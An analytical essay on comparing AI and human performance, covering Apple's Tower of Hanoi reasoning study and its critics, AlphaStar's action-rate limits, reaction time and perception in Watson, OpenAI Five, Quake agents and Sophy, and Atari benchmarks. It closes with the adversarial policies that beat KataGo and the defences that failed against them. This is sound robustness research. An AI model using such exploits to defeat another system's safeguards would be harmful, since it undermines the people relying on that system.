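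Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models stopped early without being cut off. In one informal replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. This may explain some failures, but a model that stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight discs, and after about 100 of the 1,023 for ten. They also dropped the towers of more than 12 discs. Their argument about the output limit is stronger than Lawsen's.

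The critics were right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, yet the original paper counted the models as failing. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

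That failure was not general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave solvable versions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each. The model easily solved the small puzzles with a two-person boat, as well as one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The large puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one by one, repeating the same two crossings. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist.

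### What caused the wrong moves

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches, so that the model never had to write a long answer. It still failed with about eight discs or more, and they concluded that this was partly due to a cognitive limit. But splitting the puzzle did not reduce the number of moves the model had to get right. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 73% chance of completing five discs without an error and only an 8% chance of completing eight.

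Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying a fixed error rate in this way did not fit their data well. They propose that small errors build up in the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of a text, until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of getting a task of length c entirely right is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r measures the noise. If r stayed at 0.0001, the chance would fall from 98% for a length of 50 to 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400, even though the noise had not changed.

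They tested this on a tower of ten discs with shuffled labels, and gave the models a rule for finding each move. Accuracy fell as it had in Apple's experiment and followed the formula's curve. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and the formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Still, the proposed mechanism does answer one of Apple's arguments. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed even after they turned off the random element in its choice of words, but that change would not remove errors inside the network.

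Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or recall from training. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 steps. Planting errors in the record of earlier answers made new errors more likely, so the error rate can rise during a task. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer.

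Others have made execution far more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using a separate model call for each move. Answers were sampled until one was several votes ahead of any other. If single answers are right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, a lead of four votes leaves about a 1% chance of any error in the whole solution. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found that models could carry out long solutions stably only when the task was broken up.

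These results suggest that execution, rather than planning, caused the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's data do show that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when given the method. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes careful execution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the exam is about working by hand, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about barriers to general reasoning. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) treats reported solutions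 to open problems, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond their training.

### Removing the obstacle

To tell a real deficit from an obstacle, testers should remove the suspected obstacle and keep everything else the same. Lawsen's program test changed too much, because it asked for a different kind of answer and a textbook program could satisfy it. Koplow and colleagues came closer to changing only the obstacle. Their models had to reconstruct a randomly generated logical rule, one term at a time. At each step, a model received the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. It had to work out what the known terms contributed, remove that from the data and find the next term in what was left.

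With 255 terms already known, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 got 1 answer in 100 right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got none. When they could write and run code on problems from the same pool, Sol got 44 out of 46 right and Opus got 49 out of 50. A further experiment on smaller models tested whether the improvement came from running the code. After a successful step, the researchers left the working program in view but no longer let the models run it. Accuracy on the next step was below 1%, even with three chances to revise. The models could evidently specify the right calculation but not carry it out unaided.

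Testers should also give people the same constraints they give the model. When image-recognition networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, they sometimes confidently label pictures that look meaningless to humans. Critics took this as evidence that the networks don't see anything the way we do. But Buckner reports that in 2019 Zhou and Firestone gave people a list of labels too and asked them to guess which one the machine had picked. People were right much of the time, so the labels were clearly less alien than they had seemed, though guessing a machine's answer isn't the same as seeing what it sees.

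Neither Apple's researchers nor their critics gave the Tower of Hanoi to people. A fair test would give adults the method and some rough paper, and ask them to write out all 255 moves for eight discs, with one wrong move counting as failure. A second group would do the same with real discs to move. If both groups nearly always succeeded, the models' failure would look like a real weakness in carrying out procedures. If people failed on paper but succeeded with the discs, keeping track of the position would be hard for them too. Testers could then give the models a simulator that shows the pegs after each move, and a model that still failed would have a weakness that people lack.

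## Did AlphaStar beat StarCraft professionals by thinking or by speed?

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game, usually played one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. There are no turns, so players run their economy ("macro") and steer individual units in battle ("micro") at the same time. They can't see what the opponent is doing unless one of their own units is close enough to see it. A person sees about one screenful of the map through a movable camera, plus a small overview map. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute, and fans measure their speed in actions per minute (APM).

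*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best earlier programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions a minute or view the whole map at once, yet none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. So when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, it must have had something besides speed. People disagreed about whether it made better decisions than the professionals, or just good enough ones to win with faster and more exact control.

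### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar is a neural network that first learned to imitate recorded human games. Its developers then had many versions of it play one another in a "league", and training strengthened whatever won. According to DeepMind's first account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), the league ran for 14 days, in which a single agent could play up to 200 years' worth of games.

On 12 December AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) by five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map. That suited MaNa, whom DeepMind placed among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO was a Zerg professional playing his second race. Both players faced a different agent in each game, so they could not learn one opponent's habits over a series.

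AlphaStar received a list of units with details such as health and position instead of a screen image, and it sent its commands straight to the game. The list covered the whole map at once, except for enemy units that none of AlphaStar's own units could see. TLO and MaNa had to move the camera to see a battle and aim a mouse to take part in it.

When DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game live, against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and could see and act only within its view. This version had trained for just seven days, and MaNa won. He flew two Immortals, which are heavy ground units, into the back of its base in a transport and lifted them out when defenders came. AlphaStar kept moving its whole army back and forth in response, while MaNa built the force that finished the game. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*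 (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, put the combined score in its headline. One reader replied that the fair headline was 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

Both the camera and the training time had changed, so either could explain the loss. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suggests three possible causes: the agent handled the camera badly, it had trained too little, or all the agents had obvious flaws that MaNa took six games to find. He leans towards the first two. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the one that lost to MaNa, and in training they lost 94% of their games against the agents that went on to beat him.

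DeepMind compared two agents that differed only in the camera and found that their internal ratings were almost equal. But those ratings came from games against other agents, so they would not reflect a weakness to MaNa's transport trick if no agent in the league used it. A single game is also very little evidence, since even a player who beats MaNa 80% of the time will sometimes lose to him. The loss showed that this version had a weakness a professional could exploit, but not how much the camera had hurt its play.

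### What the averages hid

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster, reacting more quickly or seeing more of the map. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's APM was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Effective actions exclude commands that achieve nothing, such as a second click on the same spot.

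StarCraft players give a lot of pointless commands. Korzekwa, who says he is not very good at the game, played the built-in computer opponent once normally and once with as many pointless commands as he could give outside battles. His average rose from 50 to 130 actions per minute, and he did about equally well in both games.

He then went through the recordings of AlphaStar's games against MaNa. In the second game MaNa was faster both on average, at 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180, and in each player's busiest five seconds, at a rate of 615 to 495. The averages are lower than DeepMind's, perhaps because his software leaves out some kinds of action.

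But MaNa hit his peak early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It gave about 41 commands in five seconds. Most of them moved units into MaNa's base, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units or lifted others off the ground to disable them, and a few kept production going at home.

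To find out how fast people play in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 more games between professionals, chosen to include players with a reputation for speed. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. In combat, they usually peaked at about 200 to 350. Higher figures tended to come from moments when a player was also giving routine orders at their base. The Finnish champion Serral, for example, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but much of that was one command repeated to turn a group of larvae into soldiers, which a player can do by holding down a key. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any human exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone.

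AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 for over five seconds on six. Its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. One of the professionals won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's commands were also perfectly accurate, which APM does not measure.

Korzekwa acknowledges weaknesses in this analysis. He relied on Reddit users to suggest fast players, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, though he is not an expert. His software also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because he measured speed over five-second periods. These errors could easily move a professional from 350 to 400, but they are unlikely to explain why AlphaStar so often passed 400 with no wasted clicks when no human clearly did. He concludes that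 AlphaStar probably won through speed, and that this is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

The games offer some support for his view. In one, AlphaStar won with Stalkers, light units that can teleport a short distance, against an army heavy in Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers easily. AlphaStar attacked on three sides at once and controlled each group precisely, which a person with one camera and one mouse cannot do. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar came out ahead whenever the armies were of similar size, that few of the games were decided by a crucial choice, and that AlphaStar won because of its mechanics.

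It also made choices that professionals would question, such as attacking up ramps into defended high ground and damaging its own army with its Disruptors, which fire explosive charges. If AlphaStar won in spite of bad decisions, it must have had an advantage somewhere else. But some of its odd choices may have been good. It built more workers than human players consider useful, and some viewers wondered whether people should copy it. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of.

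The December wins therefore show that AlphaStar could beat these two professionals at Protoss against Protoss on this map with this interface. DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions goes beyond the evidence. To support that claim, DeepMind would have needed a rematch under a tighter limit on bursts of actions, with either the same agents or new ones trained for it. DeepMind never arranged such a rematch against MaNa.

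### Why was the limit so loose?

DeepMind limited the December agents to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over sixty. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said DeepMind had taken these limits from human statistics.

Boing Boing reported a less flattering explanation from a critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen. He argued that AlphaStar had learned the pointless clicking from human games, and that under a strict limit it would have wasted its allowed actions on those clicks and never learned to play well. He suspected that DeepMind had loosened the limit to avoid this, and that the agents then learned to use the extra actions for bursts of inhuman control.

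The hypothesis fits Vinyals's remark that the agents often repeated "move" commands needlessly. But DeepMind could have dealt with the habit in other ways, such as removing useless clicks from the recordings or penalizing the agents slightly for each click. The later version of AlphaStar is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because it also began by imitating human games and played well under a limit less than half as high over five seconds. Pietikäinen could still be right about the earlier agents, which had much less training.

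A simpler explanation is that DeepMind counted all of the actions people make instead of only the useful ones. If people make 50 actions in five seconds and most of them are useless, then an agent allowed 50 useful actions in that time has a much looser limit than any human player, even though the numbers match.

Some strong players rejected the complaint entirely. They pointed out that MaNa's key-switching proves his fingers can move at 600 APM, so they argued that he slows down in a battle because he has to work out what to do, not because his fingers are too slow. Professionals spend years learning to recognise situations until they know the right response immediately, and this is much of what separates them from amateurs. On this view, AlphaStar beat MaNa at the central skill of the game, just as a chess program beats a grandmaster at speed chess by finding good moves sooner rather than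 by moving the pieces faster.

This is a good argument about deciding, but it leaves out aiming. Tapping two keys in turn takes no aim, but clicking on one damaged Stalker in a moving crowd takes an accurate mouse movement. AlphaStar only had to specify the unit. MaNa might not have been able to carry out AlphaStar's 41 commands in five seconds even if he had known them all in advance. One could separate the effects of deciding and aiming by making each AlphaStar command take as long as a human hand would need to reach the target. If the agent still won its battles, quick decisions would explain the wins.

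Whether quick decisions should count depends on the claim. They certainly count towards playing StarCraft well. But DeepMind chose the game partly because it requires long-term planning and reasoning about hidden information, and an agent that wins most battles through superior control needs less of either.

### The version on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the public system that matches players of similar rating. Vinyals and colleagues published the results in *Nature* that October. They acknowledged that people don't agree on what makes such matches fair, and they set the conditions after consulting professional players and Blizzard.

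The new limit was 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This is not directly comparable with a human's APM. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains in a footnote that one of the agent's actions can include a selection, a command and a target, which the game may count as three actions. But camera movements counted toward the agent's limit, while the game leaves them out of a human's APM.

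AlphaStar acted about 110 milliseconds after receiving an observation. It also decided in advance when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes not for several seconds. It could therefore respond to something that happened just before an observation in little more than a tenth of a second, faster than people usually manage, but it typically took almost half a second to respond to something that happened just after one.

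Vinyals and colleagues also measured how fast AlphaStar and the humans played on the ladder. These are the averages per minute for each race:

| Race | AlphaStar, all actions | AlphaStar, effective actions | Humans, all actions | Humans, effective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 260 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 234 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 317 | 205 |

The humans took more actions per minute than AlphaStar, but AlphaStar took slightly more effective ones, because the humans wasted about a third of their actions while AlphaStar wasted between a tenth and a fifth. AlphaStar's peaks were lower even when counting only effective actions. In the fastest 0.1% of measurements, its Protoss agent passed 503 effective actions per minute, while human Protoss players passed 739.

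The highest effective rate for a human Zerg player was 4,166 actions a minute, or 69 a second, which must be something like a held key rather than 69 decisions. The comparison of peaks therefore has some of the same trouble as the January averages. Korzekwa's check of the ladder games is more reassuring. In the recordings he checked, from people who believed they had met AlphaStar, AlphaStar never went above 380 APM over five seconds, and that peak came outside combat.

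The camera made AlphaStar's view more like a human's, but not the same. AlphaStar received little more than the owner and position of visible enemy units outside its camera, and not their type. But for units inside the camera, it received facts that a human must remember or work out, such as armour upgrades, the time until a unit can fire again, and which units are hidden behind others. It could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, while people have less flexibility because they must use groups they have set up beforehand. It could target places outside the camera more accurately than people can, but places inside it less accurately.

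In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view. According to the *Nature* paper, that restriction applied only to certain actions, such as placing buildings.

TLO approved the conditions. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. His opinion is well informed, since he had lost to the unrestricted version, but it isn't independent because he had joined the project and is one of the paper's authors.

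### What the limits cost

DeepMind could measure how much speed helped AlphaStar by training new agents under different speed limits, which nobody can do with a human professional. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with caps ranging from zero to no limit and rated them by Elo, a scale on which a larger gap between ratings means a more lopsided match. An agent that never acts scores 0, and the strongest standard built-in opponent, the "elite" bot, scores 603.

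| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Agent's actions per minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap made almost no difference. Even an agent limited to 26 actions a minute, roughly one every two seconds, scored far above the elite bot. An agent that slow has to choose its actions well to score that high, so this is the best evidence that AlphaStar's training produced good decisions as well as fast ones.

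Surprisingly, looser caps made the agents worse. By the paper's rating formula, the agent with the normal cap would beat the one with no cap in about six games out of ten. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training on perfecting battle tactics and explored fewer strategies. Similarly, TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and a single perfectly executed attack before the restrictions, and that its strategies became more varied soon after.

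Speed may still have helped in December. In the experiment, each agent could learn a style suited to its own cap. The December agents had learned theirs under a loose cap, and an agent that relies on exact control of Stalkers could do badly if it were slowed down afterwards. The tests were also simplified, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, shorter training, and other agents as opponents. A fast opponent may give more trouble to a human, who has to aim a mouse, than to another program, and the faster agents might have caught up with longer training.

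The camera test is less informative. Agents trained only on human games won 96% of their games against the elite bot without a camera and 87% with one, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. But in an earlier post, DeepMind rated a similar bot at about the level of Gold, one of the lower human leagues. Games against professionals involve much more fighting in several places at once, so the camera could matter more there.

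### How good was the restricted version?

Each of the three final agents, one per race, played 30 ladder games against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was AlphaStar. The Protoss agent won 25 games and the other two won 18 each. All three earned ratings at the level of Grandmaster, the top league. The Zerg agent was rated above 99.76% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, and the other two were rated above 99.8%.

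After learning only from human games, earlier snapshots of the same agents ranked above 84% of players. League training then took them to Grandmaster without raising the cap on their actions, which suggests that the improvement came from using those actions better.

Reaching Grandmaster is still some way from beating the best professionals. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says more accurately in its subtitle that AlphaStar beat all but the very best humans. The professional player TLO had a ladder rating of 6,336, against 6,275 for the Protoss agent, 6,048 for the Terran and 5,835 for the Zerg. In DeepMind's rating model, a player's chance of winning is Φ(d/568), where d is the player's lead in rating points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would therefore be expected to win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent, 69%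 against the Terran and 81% against the Zerg. With only 30 games per agent, the 54% figure is hard to distinguish from even odds.

This does not show a decline since December either. DeepMind had estimated the rating of the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, but it based that estimate on its internal league. Those agents also played only one race on one map, with a looser limit on their actions and without having to use a camera.

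Professionals are good at exploiting an opponent they play repeatedly, but Vinyals and colleagues state that the ladder games also did not directly measure how far opponents could do this to AlphaStar. AlphaStar played anonymously, which protected it, and they stopped an earlier round of games when players began to recognise it. People who studied the recordings found many weaknesses to exploit. Korzekwa describes agents that walled themselves into their own base, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a plan that was clearly failing. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses.

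This version of AlphaStar supports a modest claim of skill. With roughly human speed and a restricted view, it played about as well as a strong Grandmaster against opponents who had no chance to prepare for it. Its precision and the extra information it received may explain some of that performance, but the experiment with the caps makes it unlikely that speed explains most of it. DeepMind never tested whether this version could beat MaNa in a five-game series if he were free to study its earlier games.

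## How did other game contests treat reaction time, perception and practice?

The effects of speed, perception and practice are hard to separate in AlphaStar's few games against professionals. Other contests between people and programs make this easier, partly because some of the developers tested the effect of changing only one of the three.

### Reaction time

On *Jeopardy!*, contestants may not press their buzzers until the host has finished reading the clue. A light then comes on, and anyone who has pressed too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. In the 2011 match, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter had to react to the light, which takes people a tenth of a second or more, or guess the moment from the host's voice. IBM's Watson received an electronic signal instead, and its mechanical thumb could press the button about eight milliseconds later.

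IBM had a reasonable defence, which was that Watson pressed a real button, and only when it was confident in an answer. A person who timed the signal perfectly could still beat it, because Watson never tried to anticipate the signal. Jennings wrote afterwards that the fastest player on the buzzer also tends to win games between people. But on a clue that all three players knew, Watson would usually buzz first and win the money. Its final score of $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, therefore exaggerates how much more it knew. The producers could have compared knowledge alone by having all three write down an answer to every clue.

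OpenAI tried to bring OpenAI Five, its program for playing Dota 2, closer to human speed. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend opposing bases, and each player controls one "hero". The game runs at 30 frames a second. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program acted only on every fourth frame and based each action on the previous observation. It therefore took five to eight frames (167 to 267 milliseconds, 217 on average) to respond to a surprise. The researchers compare this with a human figure of 250 milliseconds.

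The two sides look almost even on these numbers, but the AI researcher Mike Cook complained that OpenAI Five interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans (reported in Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019, *Leveling the Playing Field*).

The mismatch probably arises because the human figure comes from controlled experiments, where people know what signal to expect and have a simple response ready. A Dota player in a fight between ten heroes has to notice the right enemy, recognise the spell, choose a counter and aim it. Berner and colleagues accept that 250 milliseconds is probably too fast for a person in a real game. OpenAI Five's reaction time stayed the same however crowded the fight was.

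In the summer of 2018, OpenAI increased the program's reaction time from 80 milliseconds to about 200, and said it had seen no sign that this changed the play. That is some evidence that reflexes weren't essential, but OpenAI was reporting an impression, not a measured comparison.

DeepMind did measure people's reactions inside a game. In the Capture the Flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, two teams try to steal each other's flag and "tag" opponents with a weapon. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found that their agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while humans took 559. If Dota players react as slowly in a real fight, OpenAI Five had a large advantage over them.

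The Quake agents were also more accurate, hitting with 80% of their shots against 48% for people. But they saw the screen at a lower resolution, and only 0.5% of their tags came at long range, compared with 17% of people's. When the researchers cut the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often but still more often than humans. DeepMind reported in 2019 that strong human players won only 21% of games against agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds.

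Sony AI's racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, started with a bigger advantage in reaction time. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that acting only ten times a second gave it no particular edge over professional players. A referee objected that how often a program acts is different from how soon it reacts. Sophy could respond in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 usually quoted for professional athletes.

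Wurman and colleagues retrained Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still set a superhuman lap time. They ran this test on Lago Maggiore, where the undelayed version won its time trial against three top drivers by only 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 seconds on the other two tracks.

A delay probably matters less in a time trial than in a race, because nothing unexpected happens on the track. Lap times were also a poor predictor of race results. In July 2021 Sophy was faster than the human drivers on every track, yet the human team won the races by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52, after its developers had improved its training. The delay test supports the claim that Sophy drives a faster lap than any human without needing faster reflexes, but it doesn't show how a delayed Sophy would do in traffic.

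### Perception and rules

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every step that described everything its team could see, including the health and position of each unit. A person sees only part of the map at a time and has to click on a unit to check its details. Canaan and colleagues quote an article in Motherboard that called this "basically cheating" and compared the program to a team with programmable mice and telepathy.

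The charge of telepathy is partly justified. The five heroes were controlled by five copies of one network, which received nearly the same information and pooled part of it after processing. Human teammates have to tell each other what they have noticed.

Berner and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to study planning, not vision, and because drawing every frame during training would have taken many times more computing power. They took care to give the program only information that a human could find out, and its data left out a few things that humans can see. They doubt that the differences biased the comparison much, but they did not test this. One way to test it would be to give each copy of the program a unit's details only after it had used an action to inspect that unit.

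The rules were also narrower than in ordinary Dota. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which cut the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. Both sides chose from the same 17, but the limit affected them unequally because OpenAI Five had trained only on the reduced game, while professionals had spent years on the full one and much of what they had learned was about unavailable heroes. Hand-written rules also determined most of the program's purchases, so its designers had already made some decisions that a human player makes during the game.

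OpenAI removed other restrictions as the project went on. In early matches, for example, nobody could fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat often decides a game. The program lost to two professional teams in August 2018, after OpenAI had lifted most of these restrictions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in a version of Dota limited to 17 heroes.

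A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams in four days. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the humans had abandoned the game, sometimes straight after the heroes were chosen. Leaving those games out barely changes the win rate, which falls to about 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117), and discarding them all would be too harsh because most people who quit were probably losing. It matters more that anyone could enter, so the win rate reflects play against whoever turned up. A team of professionals could expect to do better against the program.

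### Practice and the human yardstick

The best-known score for comparing programs with people on video games comes from Atari. As Google DeepMind (2026) recalls, its Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

A program that plays at random scores 0%, and one that matches the human scores 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's score was therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring and collecting keys, DQN earned no points and scored 0%. Its average over these two games is about 660%. Because one very high score can raise the average enough to hide a failure in another game,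 many researchers prefer the median.

The human player in the 2015 DQN results was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. DQN practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, more than 450 times as long. Even so, it beat the professional standard on 47% of the games, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

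In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde compared agents with human world records instead of the tester's scores. The record for Breakout is 864 points, the most the game allows. Against that record, the same DQN result becomes 399.5 / 862.3, or 46%. The best agents of the time also fell well short of the records on most games, and Toromanoff and colleagues argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong.

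World records can be unfair to the program, because they are the best result from a huge number of attempts, often by someone who has played one game for years. DQN also had to stop after five minutes, while record holders don't, so Toromanoff and colleagues let their agents play for much longer. The tester's scores can support the claim that a program plays better than a competent person who has just learned the game, but claiming that it plays better than every human requires a comparison with the records.

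Neither measure accounts for how much more the programs practised than people do. OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would have played for a little over four years in total. Sophy drove for more than 45,000 hours, though it needed only a day or two of training to become faster than 95% of the human players in its developers' data. These differences are evidence against any claim that the programs learned as efficiently as people, but they don't weaken the claim that the programs played well.

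Later programs needed far less practice, at least on simple games. In 2021 EfficientZero, developed by Weirui Ye and colleagues, reached a median score of 109% on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, as much practice as the tester had.

In 2026 Julian Togelius, one of Canaan's co-authors, and other researchers proposed testing AI on unfamiliar games. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they want an AI to learn a new game in roughly the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without having seen it before or practising in a massive simulation. They argue that language models do badly at this because they learned from text and not from sequences of game states and actions. When models do play well, often someone has built a harness for that particular game. In the test the researchers propose, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still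 beat AI at video games*, an AI would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store in about the time a human would need.

One comparison in Popular Science makes the gap look smaller than the argument suggests. A program trained to seek out novelty needed about four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while a typical person works out a new game in under ten hours. The program took only about four times as long, and 37 hours is already within "tens of hours". However, finishing one game is much easier than learning any of a hundred. An experiment early in 2026 supports the argument better. Seven leading models played short episodes of 100 games modelled on popular titles, and on most of the games the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

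Models have improved quickly since then. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, on its third attempt. After watching earlier models struggle with the game in January, Kenny had concluded that a person would have to build the right harness by hand, but Astra wrote its own. This weakens the argument that success depends on human-made scaffolding. It provides little evidence about performance on unfamiliar games, because people have been writing about NetHack for decades and Astra could read its source code.

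*PlayCraft* (2026) goes further and says that agents based on models such as GPT-6 can play 2D and 3D games "like human players", working out the rules from screenshots and improving as they play. It gives this as a reason to use them to test game designs, but does not compare them with people at that point. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that are new to every player, comes closer to the question Togelius and colleagues ask. To test the full claim, I would want to see people and a model start the same newly released games on the same day, with their progress compared after one, five and twenty hours.

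### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A win rate is an average over the opponents a program faced. Suppose a program beats everyone except the people who know a certain trick, and one opponent in a thousand knows it. Its win rate is 99.9%. If half of its opponents know the trick, its win rate drops to 50%, even though it plays the same way.

OpenAI opened its program to the public partly to see whether anyone could find such a trick. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, and Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten games in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would practically never do that, so this team must have been far stronger than most or have found something that kept working.

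The Quake agents did better in a similar test. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, played the same pair of agents repeatedly. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of their games and drew about 6%. This is decent evidence that there was no easy trick for beating the agents, but two people can try only a limited number of ideas in twelve hours.

Researchers searched much harder for weaknesses in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

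Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's own stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo.

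KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

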